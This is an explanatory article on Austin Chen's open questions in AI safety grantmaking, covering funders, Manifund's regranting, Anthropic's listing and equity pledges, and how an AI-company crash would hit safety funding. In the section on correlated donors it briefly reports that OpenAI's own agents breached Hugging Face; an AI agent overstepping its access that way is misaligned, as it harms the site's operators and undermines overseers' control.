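# Austin Chen's open questions in AI safety grantmaking

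## What is the post, and how does AI safety grantmaking work?

AI safety grantmaking means deciding which people and projects get philanthropic money to reduce risks from advanced AI. The recipients are mostly nonprofits and individual researchers. Some test AI models for signs of deception, while others draft policy, train newcomers or report on AI for the public. Few have paying customers, so they depend on donors. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, donors spent around $9 million on this work in 2017, and in 2025 one funder alone, Coefficient Giving, gave more than $400 million.

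*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), published on 26 November 2026, sets out questions that AI safety grantmakers have not yet settled. Austin Chen wrote them in October for an AI safety strategy summit, then collected comments from about five unnamed people "with relevant context". Their comments appear in italics to distinguish them from his own text. The figures date from mid-October.

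Chen posted the list on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety field writes, and on the EA Forum, the equivalent site for effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to help others. He wrote the post for the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week. EA Forum's *Funding Strategy Week (2025)* (2025) had invited posts for the previous year's edition on how to give, where to give and how to think about funding as a whole. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went public on 19 November, a large change since the summit. The listing prompted Shultz's *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026). Chen mentions the listing and thinks most of his questions still matter.

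The list is numbered, and the first question, the only one quoted here, is "What is p(crash)?" By p(crash) Chen means the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models) lose most of their valuation or revenue, say 80%, within two years. Several smaller questions hang from it:

- How exposed is the money for AI safety, meaning how much of it rises and falls with the value of AI companies?
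- If a crash came, what would the field's main problem then be? The commenter who raises this thinks a crash would probably make recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, much less imminent.
- Would Chinese AI development stall as well?

The comments on the odds themselves run from a 10% estimate by Claude to a hunch that the true figure is higher.

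Chen's list records the opinions of informed people, but he picked both the questions and the people he showed them to, and five comments are too few to show how opinion in the field divides. Because the commenters are anonymous, readers can't check whether someone who dismisses worries about a crash owns Anthropic shares or works for a group that depends on donations from people who do. Readers can weigh a comment's reasons against other evidence, but a comment that offers only a hunch is just one person's guess.

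### Chen and Manifund

Chen is cofounder and chief executive of Manifund, a small charity that moves money from donors to projects, most of them in AI safety. He previously ran Manifold, a for-profit startup whose site lets people bet on future events. In *About me and Manifund*, he draws on that experience to complain that grants are "not serious financial infrastructure" and will not be enough to raise the field's spending into the billions.

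Manifund lists three ways of funding a project. In open fundraising, founders post public proposals and donors fund the ones they like, much as on Kickstarter. In regranting, Manifund gives budgets to individuals who know a field and lets them make grants on their own judgment. In impact markets, which are modelled on venture capital, investors back projects that compete for charitable prizes. By late November 2026, Manifund counted 520 projects and $18 million paid out, an average of about $35,000 a project. This lifetime total is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

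Regranting is the part of this that other funders watch. In its launch post, Manifund credited the idea to the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in November 2022. As the post describes it, a donor gives money to the charity and splits it among regrantors, who choose the grants. The donor can then raise the budgets of regrantors who do well. The first ten regrantors that Manifund (2025) announced for that year included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming. Each regrantor had at least $100,000 to give in grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

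In its 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund's main example of successful regranting is Timaeus, a research group that started on $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient. Manifund treats its early grant like a startup investment and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million total it had spent on regranting. This is decent evidence that the regrantors spotted early what a much bigger funder would want later, but weak evidence that the research made AI safer, since the "return" reflects only another funder's decision to give money.

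Chen has a stake in how his questions are answered. Manifund asks donors to its regranting programme to contribute 5% towards its running costs, so it benefits when more money goes through platforms of this kind. Chen also applies for grants. In a 2026 conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, he described seeking funding for Manifund itself and for Mox, its shared workspace in San Francisco. He has seen the process fail as both a grantmaker and an applicant, which is a good reason to take his questions seriously, though his involvement is also some reason to be careful with his answers.

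### From application to payment

Part of a grantmaker's job is handling applications, which Julian Hazell (2026) calls passive grantmaking in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. Even this part involves more than approving or rejecting them, which is how people usually picture the whole job. Hazell spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team before moving to the Astralis Foundation, a newer and smaller funder.

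AI safety grantmaking often begins with a request for proposals, a public notice of what a funder wants to pay for. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) described 21 areas of technical AI safety (TAIS) research, with stars beside the funder's favourites and daggers beside those where it would set a high bar. A more recent call, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, sought work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The foundation had around $10 million to allocate, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It told applicants who already had an idea that filling in the form would take less than an hour, and that they could expect a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight.

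The grantmaker then investigates. According to 80,000 Hours, this mainly means judging how much the project would matter if it went well and whether these particular people can carry it out. Calculation helps less than it does in some other areas of charity. A grantmaker can estimate how many people will attend a conference, or the odds that a bill passes Congress, but otherwise relies on rules of thumb, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Because applicants have a motive to flatter themselves, the grantmaker also calls outside experts and people who have worked with them. The guide gives a composite case drawn from real ones, in which an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff. They have since taken anger management training and seem to get on with the new team. The grantmaker has no formula for deciding whether to mark the proposal down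 anyway.

A grantmaker who is leaning towards yes can still change the terms. Hazell's examples include asking for a budget with more of one activity and less of another, changing the length of the grant, suggesting a hire, and holding back the second half of the money until the grantee reaches agreed milestones. Some funders make unrestricted grants, which have no conditions attached. The grantmaker then writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. A proposal that seems obviously good to a specialist may need approval from a chief executive who has never heard of the problem, and Hazell considers arguing the case inside the organisation a big part of the job.

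After a grant is approved, the money goes to the grantee or to a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity that receives grants on behalf of projects without charitable status. Manifund acts as a fiscal sponsor. After receiving the money, some grantees hear from their grantmaker once a year and others every two weeks.

Luke Muehlhauser, explaining Open Philanthropy's AI grants, wrote that the organization turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across. Its reasons vary, he wrote, and outsiders can't tell from a rejection alone which one applied.

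Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors split the cost of grants they agree on, claims that the average charitable application takes more than six months. Manifund advertises that its own process takes days. Both platforms promote themselves on speed, so their figures may be exaggerated, but the complaint about the older routes has some basis. Chen called the application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the field's main funders, the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka, who helped build that fund's selection method, agreed and said he had been trying to fix the form for years.

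The other half of the work is active grantmaking, in which grantmakers seek out founders and design projects instead of waiting for applications. While at Coefficient, Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good record of bringing people into AI safety, and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, could run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and decided to go ahead because of his advice and a grant. Coefficient Giving now recruits publicly through *Project Tailwind*, calling for founders to take on unsolved problems "that no one owns".

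Nearly all of this description comes from insiders. The 80,000 Hours guide discloses that Coefficient is the organization's main funder, and its author used to work there. Hazell wrote his essay partly to persuade readers to become grantmakers. Both are good sources on the routine of grantmaking, but neither is impartial about whether the decisions turn out well.

### Who gives the money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and plans to spend more than $1 billion on it in 2026. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

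Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is the other big individual donor. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where recommenders rank the applicants and the donor decides, after seeing the rankings, how much money to put behind each recommender. Between the fund's yearly rounds, other advisers can make quicker "speculation grants". Lightcone, which helped build the method, reports that donors have used it to distribute over $100 million through this fund and a smaller programme, Lightspeed Grants.

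The Long-Term Future Fund accepts applications year-round, and its managers fund work on AI safety and other causes that affect humanity's distant future. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on AI safety giving, but also runs its own AI programme. Like both, Manifund handles other people's money, but it lets individual donors and regrantors make more of the funding decisions.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and holds shares in it. 80,000 Hours names the Foundation and Anthropic's staff as the likely source of a new wave of philanthropy, possibly tens of billions of dollars a year across all causes. No one knows how much of that will go to AI safety. Anthropic has a large number of employees, many of them newly rich, and each decides separately whether to give to AI safety, to another cause such as malaria nets, or not at all.

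Manifund's *Trace* database is a starting point for seeing where past AI safety money went. It gathers grants from public sources, which don't record private gifts.

### Shares, listings and lock-ups

Much of the new money is still equity, or shares in a company, and has not yet been turned into cash. AI companies give their staff these shares as part of their pay.

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. While a company is private, that price is what investors paid in the last funding round, and it can stay unchanged for months. A listing, or initial public offering (IPO), puts the shares on a stock exchange, where trading changes the price throughout the day. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, a record. A crash of the kind Chen asks about would now show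 up in the share price the same day, rather than at the next funding round.

Anthropic's seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard values that 80% at $112 billion at the listing price, which puts their whole holding at $140 billion, roughly 9% of the company. But they pledged a fraction of their shares, so the dollar value of the gift depends on the share price. If the shares fell by 80%, the founders could fulfill the pledge by giving about $22 billion.

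Chen's definition of a crash also mentions revenue, the money that customers pay a company over a year. A company's valuation can fall steeply while its revenue is still growing, if investors had expected faster growth. The fall reduces the wealth of a donor who holds shares.

Shareholders also can't always act when they want to. A lock-up bars insiders from selling their shares for a period after a listing, so that a rush of sales doesn't drag down the price in the first weeks. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Someone who holds $10 million in locked shares and plans to donate half can't do so yet, and the value of the planned gift changes daily.

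Once the shares are free, a donor who has not decided where to give can put them in a donor-advised fund (DAF), which is an account at a charity. The donor contributes cash or shares, usually takes the tax deduction that year, and later advises the charity on which organisations to support. In notes for a talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), Chen called Manifund "a nonprofit funding platform & DAF". The money in the account has legally left the donor, but a research group may not receive any of it for years. The value of any shares the charity has not sold still rises and falls with the company's.

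## How much money is expected, and when can it be given?

Nobody has a complete count of what donors spend on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours warns that the exact amount is hard to know. The best recent guide is the budget of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which is set to rise from more than $400 million in 2025 to more than $1 billion in 2026. The whole field is therefore probably spending somewhat more than $1 billion this year, which is a reasonable baseline for judging the new money.

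Much of the new money depends on Anthropic's listing. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. By 10 November it was proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The final price was $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that trading opened at $111.50, but the shares had fallen to $88.30 by the first Friday.

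Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale held alongside it, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). That money belongs to the company and is separate from the $112 billion that the founders have pledged to give away. The charitable money comes from shares that founders, employees and a new company fund hold or will receive.

### Three sources inside Anthropic

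Of these, the founders' pledge of 80% of their equity has the largest published value. Just over three weeks before the listing, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their whole holding at about $99 billion, using the last price private investors had paid. The higher price at the listing added more than $30 billion to the pledge's value.

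According to Anthropic's filing, the pledge is voluntary and revocable, so a founder can reduce or drop it. The pace of giving matters as much as the total. If the founders gave $112 billion in equal annual amounts, charities would receive $11.2 billion a year over ten years, or about $3.7 billion a year over thirty.

The second source is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares are worth $75 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, for example, and the company grew to $2.25 trillion, the board could add 2%. The fund would then hold 7% of the company, worth about $158 billion, which is more than double the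 original $75 billion.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure over a registered charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so they can't fund some of the work that AI policy groups do.

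Employees are the third source, and their giving is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches their equity donations with its own shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half take part in donation matching. Early hires got the most generous terms, with the company giving three shares for every one they donate. Job advertisements from Anthropic's first years offered this 3-to-1 match on up to half of an employee's equity grant, while later advertisements offered 1-to-1 on up to a quarter. The "up to 3-to-1" match cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) is therefore the top rate, and multiplying all employee giving by four would overstate the total.

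The match is large enough to show up in Anthropic's accounts. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures the company showed prospective investors included a non-cash expense, which gave a hint of how much is on its way to nonprofits. "Non-cash" means the company pays in shares. Existing shareholders bear the cost because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

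### From an employee's shares to a grant

A hypothetical engineer joined Anthropic in 2022, received 40,000 shares as part of her pay, and wants to give the most that can be matched under the early terms. Her shares are worth $3.32 million at the listing price. Her money reaches an AI safety group in six steps.

1. The shares vest, meaning that they become hers as she stays in the job. Companies commonly spread this over four years, and someone who leaves after two usually forfeits the rest. Depending on the type of award, she may also owe income tax at this point, and any shares she sells to pay it are no longer available to give.

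2. She pledges half of her grant, 20,000 shares worth $1.66 million. No charity can spend a pledge. If its terms allow her to withdraw, as the founders' terms do, a change of heart at this stage would cost charity her shares and the match.

3. She waits for the lock-up to end, which for most of her shares means spring 2027. The wait costs months, and it can cost money too if the price falls in the meantime.

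4. She transfers the shares to a donor-advised fund, and Anthropic matches them with 60,000 of its own. The match follows the gift, so whatever delays her 20,000 shares also delays the company's 60,000. Together they are worth $6.64 million at the listing price.

5. The charity that runs the donor-advised fund sells the shares. It gets the market price on the day, whatever they were worth when she made her pledge.

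6. She recommends a grant, and the charity pays it. US law sets no deadline for this step.

The matching shares are Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives this class the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except over voting and conversion. Class N shares carry no votes and generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity should be able to sell them for about as much as any other Anthropic share.

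When someone joined matters a lot. A colleague with an identical grant on the later terms could have at most 10,000 shares matched. The company would add another 10,000, bringing the total for charity to $1.66 million, a quarter of what the early hire can direct. Much of the employee money may therefore be held by a fairly small group who joined Anthropic early, especially since early startup employees tend to receive larger grants.

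The lock-up has had the clearest cost of any step so far. The engineer's gift and its match, 80,000 shares in all, were worth $8.92 million when trading opened and $7.06 million at Friday's close, and she could do nothing about the drop. More locked shares will become saleable on several later dates, and MarketWatch warns that the extra supply could push the price down over the next year. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, is a recent precedent. Its shares fell sharply in the six months after its own listing, and Pau points out in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that this hurt the employees who held on to them.

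Some money may be given sooner. The October draft of the prospectus provided for some existing shareholders to sell in the offering itself, and anyone who did so has had cash since November. For most staff, though, spring 2027 is the earliest date for large gifts. Selling the shares, choosing recipients and getting through the application process will probably take a few more months, so a research group would be unwise to count on much of this money before the second half of 2027. Until then, its budget depends mostly on its existing funders.

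### Two forecasts of yearly giving

Two widely quoted forecasts estimate how much AI wealth could add to philanthropy each year. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the first in a blog post in May 2026. She started from the valuations of leading US AI companies and estimated that they could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Pollard fairly calls this "napkin math". A calculation like this needs at least three further inputs: how much of each company belongs to people likely to give, what fraction they mean to give, and how fast they will give it. The first can be partly checked against company filings, but the other two are largely guesses.

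Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made the second forecast in a September interview with the news site Semafor. He expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Berger presented this as a modelled projection that depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has since gone public.

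OpenAI matters to the total because the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company. Olson valued that stake at about $130 billion in October, more than the Anthropic founders' entire pledge.

The published sums allow a rough check on both forecasts. The founders' pledge ($112 billion), the Public Benefit Fund ($75 billion) and the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($130 billion) add up to $317 billion. The holders would have to give away about 12% of that each year to reach $37 billion a year, and nearly 13% to reach Berger's $40 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate the holders would give about $16 billion a year.

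This check leaves out employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, other AI companies and outside investors, any of whom could add a lot. Even so, $37 billion to $40 billion seems plausible only if donors give quickly. If they give like ordinary foundations, half that amount is more plausible. The two forecasts are close, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because both depend on the same companies' valuations and on similar hopes about what the owners will do.

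The history of technology fortunes points to slower giving than the mood of people who have not yet been able to sell their shares, and it is the better evidence. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and great promise, which should push its owners to act faster than earlier generations of the rich, but he added that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, also expects young AI staff to give quickly, though his business gains if they do. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects as president of Renaissance Philanthropy, says that putting philanthropic money to work is hard and "not an automatic step".

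### How much might reach AI safety?

Both forecasts cover every cause, from malaria nets to universities. The table shows what AI safety would receive in a year if its share were 2%, 10% or 25%. These shares are illustrative and don't come from either forecaster.

| AI safety's share | Of Ransohoff's $37 billion | Of Berger's $40 billion | Of $16 billion (the 5% payout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.74 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.32 billion |
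| 10% | $3.7 billion | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 25% | $9.25 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion |

Even the smallest figure, $320 million a year, is close to what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025. At 10% of either forecast, the new money would be about four times Coefficient's plan for 2026. The totals may overlap, because some new donors will probably give through Coefficient. Berger has said his organisation "might grow a lot", although he does not expect it to dominate.

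The share going to AI safety is more uncertain than the total. Raising that share from 2% to 25% multiplies the result by more than twelve, while the slow payout and Berger's forecast differ by a factor of two and a half.

Donors have only partly revealed their intentions. The clearest signal is the Public Benefit Fund, which suggests that independent AI safety groups are not the priority. Anthropic says it will keep its AI safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. Its example of what the fund could support is help for workers displaced by AI, a problem to which Anthropic has already committed $200 million. The fund could still pay for outside safety research, but Anthropic did not create it mainly for that purpose.

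The founders' interests are broader than AI. In 2010 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote a guest post for GiveWell, a group that looks for the most effective charities. He discussed his own donations and compared the harm of an adult's death with that of an infant's. He and his cofounder Jared Kaplan were discussing which charitable causes do the most good when they were still doctoral students. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one cofounder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. This is one of the first gifts to become public since the listing, and it has no connection with AI safety.

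Employees may lean more towards AI safety. Some have close ties to effective altruism, which counts AI safety as one of its main causes, and they chose to work at a company that describes safety as part of its mission. But effective altruists also care about global poverty and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months removing obstacles to rapid growth. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to give much more to global health.

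A 25% share for AI safety would be hard to reach on this evidence. If the Public Benefit Fund gave nothing to outside AI safety work and the three big pools paid out at the same rate, the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation would have to devote about a third of their giving to AI safety for the overall share to reach 25%. They would need to devote about 13% for the overall share to reach 10%, which seems possible for people who have spent their careers worrying about AI. A share between 2% and 10% is more sensible to plan around. That would be roughly $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year at the slower payout rate, or $0.7 billion to $4 billion a year at the forecasters' rate.

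## How much of the money depends on the value of AI companies?

Every forecast of yearly giving depends on share prices, which can change a lot in a day. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the day of the listing and at $88.30 the next day. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders still owns about 240 million shares. They have pledged 80% of their equity, so the drop cut the value of the pledge by about $12 billion, roughly twelve times what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026.

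Chen assumes that the money of lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation depends on the value of AI companies. He suspects that "funders like Jaan [Tallinn] and Dustin [Moskovitz] are pretty leveraged into AI" too. He seems to use "leveraged" to mean only that they have large investments in AI, not that they invested borrowed money. Chen is right that both men invested in Anthropic early, but neither has published what share of his wealth that investment makes up.

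### The arithmetic of a fall

If AI equity makes up a share *w* of the money behind AI safety and its price falls by a fraction *d*, the funding base shrinks by *w* × *d*. For example, if *w* is 70% and *d* is 80%, the base loses 56%. A field with $100 million behind it would have $44 million left, with $14 million in AI shares and $30 million in other assets.

This assumes that the other $30 million keeps its value. If it also falls by a fraction *e*, the total loss becomes *w* × *d* + (1 − *w*) × *e*. With *e* at 30%, the field loses 65% and ends up with $35 million.

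### AI shares held directly

The OpenAI Foundation's main known asset is its 26% stake in OpenAI, so its *w* is probably close to 100%. Olson values the stake at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. That is a private-market price, so it may lag behind the company's real prospects.

The wealth of Anthropic's founders is nearly as concentrated. In the offering, each sold about 3.38 million shares, only 1.4% of their holdings, for some $280 million.

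Employees hold more than the founders do. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts their total at nearly $250 billion at the listing price, made up of about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its holder gains only the difference between that price and the market price. Anthropic's options have an average fixed price of $2.91, so most would still be worth something after a crash. If the shares fell 80%, from $83 to $16.60, the gain on an average option would fall by 83%. An employee whose options had a fixed price of $20 would have no gain to donate.

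The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will start with only Anthropic shares, so an 80% fall in their value would cut the fund from $75 billion to $15 billion. A rise in the company's value would affect the fund even more strongly, because the board may then add shares.

Moskovitz and Tuna, whose Facebook fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, matter most for today's grants. They were also among Anthropic's earliest investors, and a *New York Times* report quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, puts the value of that stake in the billions. In early 2025 the couple moved it to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer took the risk off the couple and put it on whatever causes the nonprofit supports. (Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI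 in 2017, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) mentions, was a gift to what was then a nonprofit lab, so it adds nothing to their holdings.)

The best public figure for the rest of their charitable money is in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which lists assets of $7.94 billion and expenses of $377 million for 2024. Those accounts predate the transfer. If the couple's charitable assets consist of that $7.94 billion plus the Anthropic stake, *w* would be about 20% for a stake of $2 billion and about 50% for a stake of $8 billion, both of which fit the description "billions". Private foundations must attach a list of their corporate stock to their tax return, so if Good Ventures received the shares, a later filing could show the size of the stake. If another kind of charity received them, the public may never see a list.

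Tallinn has said, roughly, that his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He also holds cryptocurrency. When someone asked why the Survival and Flourishing Fund could not make every grant its evaluators wanted, he cited crypto prices and the difficulty of selling stakes in private companies. The fund's grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear in its published list. These facts don't give a value for *w*, but if difficulty selling startup shares limits his grants, he presumably has a lot of them. Anthropic's listing should make selling easier once he is free to do so.

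| Holder | Known AI holding | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, about $130 billion | What else it owns |
| Anthropic's founders | About 240 million shares each | How fast they will sell and give |
| Anthropic's employees | Options and shares worth nearly $250 billion | How much they will give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, about $75 billion | Whether it will sell any shares |
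| Moskovitz and Tuna | An Anthropic stake worth billions, now in a nonprofit | Its size, and who holds it |
| Tallinn | An early Anthropic stake | Its size, and his total wealth |

The table uses these holdings to make a rough estimate for AI safety as a whole. Existing funders give about $1 billion a year. Most of that comes from Coefficient, so the table applies the 20% to 50% range for Moskovitz and Tuna to all existing funders. The new money is almost entirely AI equity, and the table uses low, middle and high figures of $0.3 billion, $1.6 billion and $4 billion a year for new giving to AI safety. The estimate assumes that donors cut their giving in proportion to their losses and that only AI equity falls in value.

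| New money per year | AI equity's share of all funding (*w*) | Funding lost if AI equity falls 80% | Funding left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | 38–62% | 31–49% | $0.7–0.9 billion |
| $1.6 billion | 69–81% | 55–65% | $0.9–1.2 billion |
| $4 billion | 84–90% | 67–72% | $1.4–1.6 billion |

So the 70% in the illustration is realistic for a couple of years from now, though probably too high for today. The last column is less alarming than the one beside it. In the middle case, a crash would leave the field with about as much money as it has now. It would still do harm, because groups that had doubled their staff on the new money would have to let many of them go.

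### Exposure through everything else

A funder can sell all its AI shares and still lose money when AI companies fall in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon and Google together own about $316 billion of Anthropic, more than twice the founders' combined holding. Anyone with an ordinary index fund owns part of both companies, and so a small part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google are worth trillions of dollars and could survive losing most of that stake, though the loss would be painful. They probably have more at risk in the computing capacity they have built to sell to AI companies.

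Moskovitz and Tuna's older wealth isn't a complete hedge against a fall in the value of AI companies either. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is one of the biggest spenders on AI. Moskovitz also cofounded Asana, a listed software company. The figures in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* imply that he was worth about $10 billion in March 2026, but the mix of his assets is not public.

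Prices in the sector already move together. Anthropic's second-day fall came during a wider retreat in technology shares, and Pollard connects the sector's volatility to high borrowing costs and turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. One of Chen's commenters has heard Anthropic employees say that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, but isn't sure it's true. Employees of an AI company are well placed to know how much others spend on AI, but they may overrate its importance to everyone else. If the Anthropic employees are right, *e* in the formula is large, and even a funder with no AI shares would have to cut its grants.

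### Why many donors can amount to one

AI safety is about to go from a few large donors to thousands. That makes its funding safer in one respect, because if one donor loses interest, the others can carry on.

A fall in share prices is different because it affects all of them at once. When five funders each have a one-in-ten chance of losing most of their money, the chance that all five lose it is one in 100,000 if their losses are independent, but one in ten if they all own the same shares.

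Most real cases lie between these extremes. The correlation, *r*, measures how closely two fortunes move together. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they move perfectly together. For *n* funders of equal size and riskiness, the number of independent funders that would give the same protection is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*). With an illustrative correlation of 0.8, five funders give the same protection as 1.2 independent ones, and 5,300 funders, one for each Anthropic employee, give only as much as 1.25.

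Owning some of both OpenAI and Anthropic protects against trouble at one of them. If the government shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot, as Chen imagines, the OpenAI Foundation might be unharmed or even gain. But a general loss of faith in AI companies, which is what Chen's first question is about, would lower the value of both.

The new donors may also share an adviser. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two expected main vehicles for new AI wealth. According to Transformer, Coefficient has called for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Donors who decide for themselves could do that, and correct each other's mistakes about which projects to fund, even if they all hold Anthropic shares. But they would still all run short of money at the same time if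 those shares lost much of their value.

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a derivative of AI valuations, like a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Her example is Redwood Research, a safety group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought Redwood in after its own agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Stan is right about future funding, but her argument fits Redwood less well because Coefficient's money has so far come overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune.

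### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has suddenly lost a major funder once before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. By September it had committed about $160 million to grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes, according to its website. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

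Some grantees never received money they had counted on. Others had received it but faced a clawback, in which a bankrupt company's administrators recover past payments to repay its creditors. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems honest, announced that it would return $1.25 million. FTX's administrators went to court for information about $6.5 million FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, another research nonprofit.

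Open Philanthropy made emergency grants. One of its grantmakers, who had started only that autumn and later led its technical AI safety team, worked on them full-time until late January 2023. Open Philanthropy's own spending in the field was small compared with the shortfall, as it had recommended only about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022.

An AI crash would be less damaging than FTX's collapse in some ways. FTX was a fraud, whereas Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, as Transformer points out. Jeff Kaufman, who works on pandemic detection and has written about the coming donations, told Transformer that gifts from legitimately earned shares would not face clawbacks even if the whole industry collapsed. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, but that doesn't affect the legal point. Grants that research groups had already received would be much safer than FTX's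 grants were.

Donors who owned their shares honestly could also wait for a recovery. The Future Fund's grantees could not expect one, even though FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was gaining value. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024. The money went to repaying FTX's customers.

Grantees would be harder to rescue after an AI crash than they were after FTX failed. FTX was one firm, and the people who helped its grantees had made their fortunes elsewhere. But Meta's shares had lost about three quarters of their value in little more than a year before FTX failed, and whatever part of Moskovitz's wealth was still in Meta fell with them. In an AI crash, the remaining donors would own some of the same shares as those who had stopped giving, and far more groups would need help.

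Grantees' losses would depend heavily on when their money arrived. A group with a two-year grant already in the bank would lose nothing on the day of the crash. But a group that had hired staff because it expected the Anthropic engineer's planned gift would receive about $1.3 million, instead of the $6.64 million that the gift and the company's match were worth at the listing price.

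## How likely are AI companies to lose most of their value within two years?

The odds of a crash affect how much a funder should do about one. The commenter who relayed Claude's 10% estimate to Chen would have guessed higher. They are "generally quite bullish" on AI but consider p(crash) "not that low". Another comment suggests asking AI forecasters, because "AIs are now superhuman at forecasting".

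A 10% estimate is defensible for Anthropic alone. But two people who agree about everything related to AI could give answers as far apart as 3% and 17% because they interpret the question differently.

### What would count as a crash?

Chen defines losing most of their value as an 80% drop in "valuation/revenue" from "current numbers" within two years, which is clear enough for a summit discussion but too loose to settle a bet.

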